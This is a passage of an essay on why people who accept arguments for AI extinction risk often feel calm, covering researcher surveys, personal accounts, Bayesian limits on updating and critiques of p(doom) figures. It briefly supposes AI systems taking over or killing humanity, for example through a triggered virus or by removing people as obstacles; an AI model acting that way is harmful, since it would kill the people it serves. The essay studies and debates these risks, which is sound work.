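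The 3.4% is a narrow count. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% disempowerment. Together with the 3.4%, these add up to at most 12%, or less if any answers fell into more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the coding, also says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She describes the survey as asking what keeps researchers up at night, but the question didn't mention sleep.

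The figure is low mainly because people could name only one concern. Suppose 1,000 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance, are nearly certain that AI will spread lies, and worry most about the lies. None of them would name extinction, which is consistent with a survey finding that they give it a median probability of 5%.

Asking for a probability of extinction also makes people who have never considered it give a number, and they may not like to write zero. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published estimates are too high. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid putting off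 any particular group, and found no sign of a large bias, but people could still leave once they had seen the questions.

The open-ended question also has problems. O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters of them from universities, so probably few came from the leading AI companies. Respondents may also have named whatever was in the news that week. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A person can think AGI inevitable and expect it to be safe, so the low figure in the first group doesn't establish a gap between belief and fear. To test for one, somebody would have to ask the same researchers both questions, in random order, and also ask how often they feel afraid.

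### What people say it feels like

First-person accounts give more information about fear than the surveys do, but they come from people who chose to write or talk about their feelings. They may therefore underrepresent people who feel nothing, who have less to write about.

A man who lectures on global catastrophes says he thinks every day about the chance that his two-year-old son won't grow up, but that it doesn't bother him very much. He reasons that his son will more likely than not reach old age, and that the boy's odds were worse as a newborn in intensive care. The father says he was anxious as a young man and stopped worrying years later, when he decided that worry was a problem he could do something about.

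The founder of PauseAI says he thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months. He has kept campaigning, but says he sometimes has to ignore the danger to function.

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety had panic attacks in 2022 after reading the conversation that convinced Blake Lemoine that Google's chatbot was sentient. By 2023 the therapist had moved into the field himself and described the work as a lot of fun. Most of his clients in the field are anxious about existential risk. Some fear for their children, some fear endless suffering more than death, and others are too anxious to work, which makes them more anxious. He says his clients are a small and biased sample.

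One parent in the effective altruism community describes deliberately limiting how much they feel about AI risk. A detailed scenario of an AI takeover left the parent in tears, mostly at the thought that their son might not reach adulthood, and they now avoid dwelling on it for fear of becoming permanently less able to enjoy life or work. It helps them to remember a friend's point that AI may increase the son's expected lifespan, because he could live much longer if things go well. The parent was badly shaken when a friend's spouse developed a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal, even though the parent isn't confident that the chance of human extinction is that low.

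This parent's friends vary just as much. One had months of low mood when AI progressed faster than expected, and another still has bouts of tears. A third compares the situation to crossing a very high glass bridge. He doubts the glass will hold, but he mostly looks ahead and feels normal. Now and then he looks down and vertigo overwhelms him. Gendler describes the opposite mismatch in visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, who feel afraid although they believe the glass will hold.

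### Sick leave and changed plans

There seems to be no published survey of anxiety or burnout among people who work on AI risk. The most specific report concerns the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI companies' advanced models from outside. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several of the institute's staff had taken leave for mental health reasons, according to a Korean account of the story by 이 (2026), *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?"). This does not show how common such leave is at the institute. Mental ill health is a common reason for long absences across British workplaces, and the institute's staff may be overworked as well as frightened.

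People trying to enter the field can also be distressed, even when AI isn't the original cause. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes treating signs of trouble as failures of discipline while trying to break into AI safety, but also mentions depressive feelings going back many years. The writer put off the post for about six months, partly because AGI seemed so close that there might be little point.

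Others have changed their plans in larger ways. The psychotherapist moved into AI governance, and PauseAI's founder gave the campaign time he might have spent on his software company. One of the parent's acquaintances finds ordinary decisions difficult because they can no longer picture what the stages of a child's life will look like.

### Who enters the field, and who stays

PauseAI's founder suspects that the field attracts people who are comfortable with abstractions. They can think about frightening possibilities without feeling bad, which lets them follow the argument to its conclusion and stay calm once they accept it.

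A modest difference in who joins AI safety could make the field much calmer without changing anyone's feelings. Suppose 1,000 people accept the argument, and 300 of them are calm by temperament. If 15% of the calm people and 5% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 45 calm people and 35 others. More than half of the newcomers are calm, compared with 30% of the people who accepted the argument.

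Some people seem unusually calm in danger. In the early 1980s, Stanley Rachman and his colleagues tested British bomb-disposal operators on a difficult task under threat of electric shock. Operators with medals for gallantry had lower heart rates than comparable colleagues without them. But the groups were small, and calmness matters more in bomb disposal than in research. AI safety may also attract anxious people. The psychotherapist says his own anxiety helped draw him to the field. Nobody appears to have measured people's temperament before they joined and then tracked who stayed and who left, so it isn't clear whether selection for calm or for anxiety is stronger.

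### Getting used to it

Fear often fades with repetition. In 1967 Walter Fenz and Seymour Epstein reported that novice parachutists' heart rates climbed until they jumped, while experienced jumpers' heart rates peaked earlier in the flight and had dropped by the time they jumped. Many safe landings have taught an experienced jumper something true about the danger. An AI researcher who has heard warnings for five years without seeing a catastrophe has learned much less, because the warnings are mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

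Repeated exposure can also distress people. Ruth Spence and her colleagues found that content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from websites, were more distressed the more often they saw it. This is one reason to doubt that people who read about catastrophe all day will automatically grow calm.

The first-person accounts give mixed evidence for habituation. The psychotherapist went from panic to enjoyment in about a year, as habituation would predict, but he also changed jobs in that time. PauseAI's founder was calm for seven years and then spent two months crying. Habituation can't explain his earlier calm, because he hadn't yet felt the fear that it would have reduced.

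### How people talk at work

Professional habits could hide fear or reduce it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes Coxon's remark that senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press, which is about hiding it. The psychotherapist has felt the same pressure. He thinks superhuman AI might be two years away but is tempted to say ten so that people won't think he's crazy. If others give in to that temptation, their public estimates will understate the danger they see as well as hide their fear.

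Climate scientists report something similar. In 2017, Lesley Head and Theresa Harada described how a small group they interviewed in Australia stressed dispassion, suppressed their emotions, joked, and switched off from work. The scientists looked calm partly because they were skilled at managing painful feelings as part of their job.

There is less evidence that professional language removes fear. The best-known account comes from Carol Cohn, who spent about a year among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s. She wrote that the more she used their vocabulary, with terms such as "collateral damage", the less frightened of nuclear war she became. "P(doom)" may have a similar effect, since colleagues can argue over 10% or 15% without picturing a death. But Cohn was only one observer, and spending her days with people who weren't afraid may also have reduced her fear. People who use numbers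 can also still sound alarmed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Having something to do

People who work on a danger may feel that they have some control over it, and even a false sense of control can be calming. In an experiment published in 1970, James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel gave students a series of electric shocks, then told half the students that reacting quickly would make the shocks shorter. The shocks became shorter for everyone, but the students who believed their quick reactions had shortened them showed fewer signs of stress in skin measurements.

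An alignment researcher may get a similar benefit from going to work, whether or not the research reduces the risk. But antinuclear activists also thought they could help prevent a war, and in some studies they were more worried than other people. Having influence also brings responsibility. PauseAI's founder says that when he emails politicians he feels as if a mistake could put lives at risk, and enjoys it much less than his ordinary job writing software.

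People who leave the field could help to settle this. They should become more afraid after leaving if work gave them a sense of control, and less afraid if it mainly kept the danger on their minds. The psychotherapist's experience fits the second explanation, because he noticed that he was hardly thinking about AI when illness kept him from working for a couple of months. But he is only one person, and the illness itself may have taken his mind off AI.

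### Advice on how much to feel

Nate Soares advised against constant grimness about ten years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He imagines that everyone has an inner gauge of grimness with perhaps seven settings, or twelve at most. Many people think they should turn it up whenever they learn that the world is in worse trouble. Soares thinks this is hopeless because, with billions of lives at stake, the gauge would either stick at its maximum or swing with events unrelated to a person's day. He says grimness is for buckling down when work gets hard. The rest of the time, a person can be curious, playful or relaxed, and can look squarely at the state of the world, resolve to change it, and then go on a picnic.

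The parent who limits the feeling similarly thinks that people owe the world their help rather than their sadness. Both accept that the danger is real. They advise people on how to live with their estimate of the risk and keep working, without suggesting that they lower it.

A writer who often tries to persuade people about AI risk disagrees. The writer thinks people who have fully absorbed the argument look like deer in the headlights, and those who call it an interesting thought experiment have not taken it in. The writer recommends an exercise to help readers absorb it. They imagine a party at home, greet each friend by name, and then watch their friends collapse one by one as an AI system triggers a virus they were already carrying. The exercise is meant to hurt, because the writer thinks the pain brings people's motives into line with their beliefs. But the writer says anyone who isn't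 ready should skip it, and admits to doing it only half-heartedly.

Someone could follow both pieces of advice by picturing the catastrophe once to grasp what is at stake, then returning to their usual level of fear. Nobody seems to have tested whether either makes people work better or stay in the field longer. The claim that absorbing the argument always hurts is also doubtful. The father who lectures on catastrophes pictures the danger very concretely, as the loss of his own son, and says he is mostly fine.

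## Whether the calm is a mistake

Suppose Maya gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years and feels fine. She might take her calm as a sign that the argument is wrong, reasoning that she would be frightened if she could see it was right. Or the argument may be sound, and she may be failing to fear something that deserves fear. Whether more fear would do her or anyone else any good is a separate question. Maya could decide, for example, that the danger is real and frightening but that fear would only get in her way.

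### The head and the gut

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes having been in much the same position. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to think the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the danger felt abstract. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he asked someone at the office how to picture AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". He met some people who were badly frightened, and many others who accepted the argument intellectually but still felt that ordinary life would go on.

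At the time he thought this mismatch might count against the argument, because a person's gut sense of what is real can pick up something their reasoning has missed. He still thinks that anyone who professes a belief without feeling or acting on it should wonder why, and that people who urge others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. But he now trusts his own gut less about AI, partly because he can think of cases where gut feeling plainly fails.

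Feeling calm about a danger is not evidence that the danger is unreal. Young men who enlisted for war might have said, if asked, that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die. But surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, they didn't expect it in the way they later would. Carlsmith quotes Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Death is a clearer example because the belief that we will die is not in doubt. A woman who has always known she will die may feel calm for years and still be stunned when a doctor shows her scans of a fatal illness.

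These examples show that people can be calm about something both true and terrible, but not that the danger from AI is real. Men who enlisted for a war that never came would have felt just as calm.

Carlsmith also noticed gut reactions to things he had already predicted. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated world and held a Valentine's Day party, and he suddenly felt it more likely that he was living in a simulation. He had learned almost nothing new, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed.

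### How far a belief should be able to rise

If Maya expects to be much more convinced of the danger in a few years, she may have a reason to be more convinced now. Probability theory sets a limit on this. It does not forbid predictable changes of mind, as people sometimes suppose. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. This person should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. There is a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, and the average is

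0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

Only the average has to stay where it is. A limit on large rises follows. Let p be a person's credence in catastrophe now, and q the chance they give to its ever reaching some higher level, c. If they trust their future judgement, then in the cases where they reach c, they should expect catastrophe to follow with probability c. Those cases alone contribute q × c to what they believe today, so

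q × c ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ p/c

Someone whose estimate is 1% should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%. If they thought the chance was 60%, their estimate should already be at least 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%.

| Credence now | Possible later credence | Highest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

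The last row starts from an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous. A person with that credence should be almost certain that no future model, accident or expert will make them even slightly worried.

The limit applies only to increases in someone's credence in doom. As one of Carlsmith's readers points out, someone at 10% can give a 60% chance to falling to 5% if they give the other 40% to rising to 17.5%. But people who are nearly certain of doom should see little chance of becoming much more hopeful. Someone at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, and should think it at most 1% likely that this will ever reach 1%.

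Carlsmith wrote when GPT-4 was new, and he used GPT-6, which has since come out, to illustrate how distance leads people astray. Imagine someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". Thinking about it from years away, they put the chance of doom at 20% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, which gives

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

Then they meet the model, are badly shaken, and find that they are at 50%. Had they foreseen this reaction and trusted it, they would have started at

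0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The mistake could in principle cost them money. Before the model came out, they expected a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes to be worth $20 to them, so they would have agreed to sell one for $30, but it is now worth $50 to them.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%. Together these imply that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8% (5 out of 65). When he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

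### When growing worry is no mistake

Some people should expect to become more worried. Suppose Maya's brother gives a 50% chance that companies will build AGI by 2040, a 20% chance of doom if they do, and no chance if they don't. His credence in doom is 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. If AGI arrives by then, his credence will double to 20%. He gives that a 50% chance, which is the most the rule allows. His worry may well rise, but that won't mean he is too relaxed now.

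Carlsmith takes a similar example from Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him. A mile downstream, he will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. He now puts his chance of dying at 8%, and he is 80% confident that he will find no sign and raise that estimate to 10%. Even then, he will probably survive.

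The example works only because the man can't hear how big the waterfall is until he reaches it. If people can find out beforehand whether an AI system would be dangerous, anyone who thinks it is probably safe should expect much of the evidence to be reassuring. The rule still limits how far anyone's worry should rise. If Maya's brother expects to be at 60% on the day AGI arrives, he should be at 30% today.

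The forum writer who was frightened by the attack on Hugging Face could be in either position. If the writer had thought such an attack unlikely, it was new information, and raising the estimate was sensible. If the writer had already expected something like it, either the old estimate was too low or the new one is too high.

However, the rule applies to credence, not fear. Volunteers waiting for an electric shock grew more tense as it approached, although they had learned nothing new about it. So Maya can consistently be calm today and predict that she will be terrified the night before somebody switches on a superintelligence.

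### The case for trusting the gut

The rule works only if the future self is a good judge. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they will judge the risk less well on the plane than at home. Someone who expects GPT-7 to frighten them could make the same argument. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one because it will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. He also thinks that if he one day meets powerful AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that seriously too.

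Intuition can also reflect expertise. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about intuition for years, agreed that people can trust it where events follow regular patterns and they have had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Chess masters meet these conditions, but nobody does for superintelligence. Still, if Maya has seen a dozen clever arguments for strange conclusions fail, her calm may be a kind of epistemic learned helplessness, a distrust of persuasive arguments that she feels rather than chooses.

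How much Maya should learn from her own calm depends on whether she would feel any different if the danger were real. Suppose that people like her are calm 90% of the time when an alarming argument is wrong and 30% of the time when it is right. Starting at 10%, her odds of doom are 1 to 9, and her calm multiplies them by 30/90:

1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 10% likely might take her own calm as evidence against it. If 90% of people like her would be calm when there was no danger, but only 30% when the danger was real, her calm would be strong evidence, and she should lower her estimate to about 3.6%. But people also stay calm because a danger is hard to picture, years away, or ignored by everyone around them, and those reasons apply whether or not the argument is right. If 80% would be calm even when the danger was real, she should only lower her estimate to 9%.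 The better these reasons explain her calm, the less it should change her estimate.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example of calm that was weak evidence about the danger. He admits that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because he was afraid of what it might demand of him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. His reasons for doubting the danger had been the ones that occur to people first, and when he began reading he found that they had well-known answers. He doesn't say that those answers are right, and he remains very uncertain.

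Gut feelings about AI also change from day to day. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, while on others he finds the argument oddly specific and can hardly remember it. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, Maya may feel calm on a given afternoon only because she has forgotten the alarming part for the moment.

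He uses a comic example to warn against taking this arithmetic too literally. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, a person says one in 10^50, and a moment later says one in 10^40. By the rule, that change should have had at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of happening. But the person changed the number without learning anything about potatoes, because the first answer was never a real credence.

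### Critics of the numbers

If p(doom) figures are like the potato figures, then calm people have nothing to reconcile with their calm. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters base tomorrow's chance of rain on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no such record, and she thinks that averaging many experts' hunches produces only another hunch. (She also says that Hubinger's 10% is for 2030. He said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.)

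The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They look for anything that could justify such a number to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nothing that has happened so far is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence.
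- **A theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable model of AI.
- **A track record.** People might trust a forecaster who has usually been right before. But imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

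A forecaster could greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who already worry about AI are drawn to the field and a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting. The two groups had months to persuade each other but mostly failed to do so.

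This is a good reason not to rely on the difference between 5% and 15%, but a poor reason for calm. A walker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom has no statistics on it either, and does not conclude that it is safe to eat. Carrying on as normal implies that the risk is too small to matter, and that estimate has no more data behind it than Hubinger's. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments don't start preparing for alien landings just because nobody can calculate the odds. They are right that ignorance alone should not frighten anyone. People who fear AI need some positive reason to expect trouble, and they think the argument and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face provide one.

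An event also doesn't have to be repeatable for people to sensibly give it a probability. Alexander has defended such probabilities several times, most directly in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he compares the chance that AI destroys humanity with the chance that a particular candidate wins an election. The comparison supports his case less than it might, because elections, unlike the destruction of humanity by AI, resemble earlier events.

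Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports lower estimates from a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives a far worse event a more than 10% chance of happening in less than half the time to 2050. If the AI forecasts are right, Maya's 10% estimate needs more explanation than her calm.

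In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill everyone, and he says he has never seen anyone do so convincingly.

One reply is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say how they will lose, but can be fairly sure that they will. But the beginner can judge from thousands of earlier games, and nobody has watched a superintelligence take on humanity. Marcus's doubt therefore seems a fair reason to lower the estimate, especially for extinction rather than a disaster that leaves survivors. However, Marcus is talking about the next four years, and someone could agree with him about those and still accept Hubinger's estimate, because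 Hubinger is mainly worried about later systems.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing about probabilities concedes too much. In his view, the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that skill at building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. That is a reason to give experts' estimates less weight, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. People outside the industry can assess the argument for themselves, as Gowers is trying to do.

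Sceptics have also drawn comfort from limits that AI then passed, when they should have asked how likely those limits were to last. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls a debate from 2022. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but the psychologist Steven Pinker did not. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

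However, more capable AI need not be murderous, and no amount of progress in mathematics will settle whether a system would be motivated to kill everyone. Pinker (2026) is still sceptical in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with a scenario that Alexander helped to write, where an AI system cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills everyone because people are in the way. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

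Part of this disagreement is about how people interpret probabilities. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that when an expert gives a percentage, most listeners assume the expert calculated it by an established procedure. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% would be angry to learn that it was a guess. So a member of the public who finds an expert's "10%" less alarming than a measured 10% risk may be interpreting the number correctly.

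### Whether fear would fit

Suppose the danger is real and Maya's 10% is about right. *The Moralistic Fallacy*, a 2000 paper by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel it. Fear fits what is dangerous, as envy fits an enviable possession. A cruel joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. The fallacy is to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

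People make similar mistakes about AI. There may be no use in worrying about it, but that does not make AI any less dangerous. And proving that AI is dangerous does not by itself give Maya a reason to spend her evenings terrified.

D'Arms and Jacobson also separate an emotion's shape from its size. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape, because there is no danger. Panic over a mild wasp sting has the right shape but is too large. If the AI argument is right, some fear of AI has the right shape, but it is much harder to say how large that fear should be.

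Fear can also be fitting without being constant. Every day people have reasons for grief, amusement and awe that they don't respond to, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. The philosopher Berislav Marušić has written about a similar puzzle. After his mother died, his grief faded quite soon, although his reason for grieving, her death, had not changed. Somebody who was terrified of AI in 2023 and is calm now, with the same p(doom), is in a similar position. It seems odd to call either of them mistaken, but it also seems odd to say that their reasons no longer apply.

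### A sixty-year-old's risk

Ordinary mortality gives a rough way to judge the size. If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance of death over ten years means a yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

In recent life tables from the US Social Security Administration, the yearly chance of dying reaches that level in the late fifties for men and the mid-sixties for women. Because the chance rises with age, a man in his mid-fifties or a woman of about sixty already has roughly a 10% chance of dying within ten years. Most people of that age are not terrified, and their friends don't take their calm as a sign that they doubt the figures. If their calm is acceptable, Hubinger's seems acceptable too.

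Comparing the risk from AI to a sixty-year-old's ordinary risk of dying leaves out important differences. The AI risk would add to the ordinary one. A sixty-year-old has also had decades to get used to the idea of dying, has already lived most of a normal lifespan, and can reduce the risk by, for example, taking blood pressure pills. And when a sixty-year-old dies, their children and their town usually survive, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

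The comparison with ordinary risk changes most for children. An American ten-year-old's ordinary chance of dying within a year is roughly one in 10,000, so a 1.05% risk from AI would be about a hundred times larger. If a doctor told the parents of a healthy girl that she had a 10% chance of dying before she was twenty, they would understandably be frightened. The probability is the same as the sixty-year-old's. So the life table is a fair defence of Maya's calm about her own death, but a much weaker defence of her calm about her daughter's.

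The calculation also spreads the risk evenly over time, but Hubinger does not. Someone who shared his view might reasonably feel little fear today and expect to feel much more later, as a woman with a slow-growing tumour might before it starts to spread.

### Whether fear would help

Fear can do harm even when it is warranted. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student describes what happened when they began to feel what they already believed about death in general and AI in particular. They became depressed, lost much of the will to work, thought less clearly, deferred exams and ran a university group badly. They also cared less about helping others and more about saving themselves. They did examine their beliefs about AI much more closely and improved them somewhat, but they judged the gain small and not worth the harm.

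The student gives several reasons why others might fare better. The student has a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that involves brooding, had other troubles at the time, and had always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, so had little to gain from trying to feel them. Their advice is only that people who can likewise already act on what they believe need not try to feel it. Carlsmith replied that how to treat one's gut well is a separate question from what one can learn from it. His essay also warns that making doom vivid isn't always productive.

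Fear can also distort the estimate of risk it is supposed to match. About two months after the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues prompted some of nearly 1,000 Americans to focus on what made them afraid and others on what made them angry. The frightened group gave higher estimates than the angry group of the risk of terrorism and of catching flu. If fear of AI works the same way, Maya could try to feel as much fear as a 10% risk warrants, but that fear could raise her estimate to 15%, which would seem to warrant more fear.

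Fear may also lead people into greater danger. After the same attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. Something similar could happen with AI if fear of a careless rival persuades a company to build superintelligence first. Marcus thinks alarm has already backfired. He says investors give billions more each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone, which makes the leading companies richer and more powerful. But investors had other reasons to put money into AI, so it is hard to know how much the warnings added.

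The main argument for fear is that it motivates people to act. Experiments on frightening messages suggest that it has a small effect, mostly when there is something specific people can do. Fear is therefore more useful to a researcher who could change jobs, or a minister who could propose a treaty, than to an accountant with no obvious way to help.

People can also act without much fear. Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and he later asked Gowers to advise the institute he was founding. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he agreed because the stakes were so high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He notes that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average, an estimate that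 doesn't depend on how he feels.

Carlsmith suggests that people can also motivate themselves by imagining how they will look back on these years. He recalls the end of *Schindler's List*, when Oskar Schindler, who has saved more than 1,100 people, weeps over the car he could have sold to save ten more. If AI turns out badly, people will feel something similar about what they did with this time. They may also feel foolish if the danger was never real. Carlsmith adds that imagining this can push people into a permanent state of emergency, in which they use up their money and energy and stop thinking clearly.
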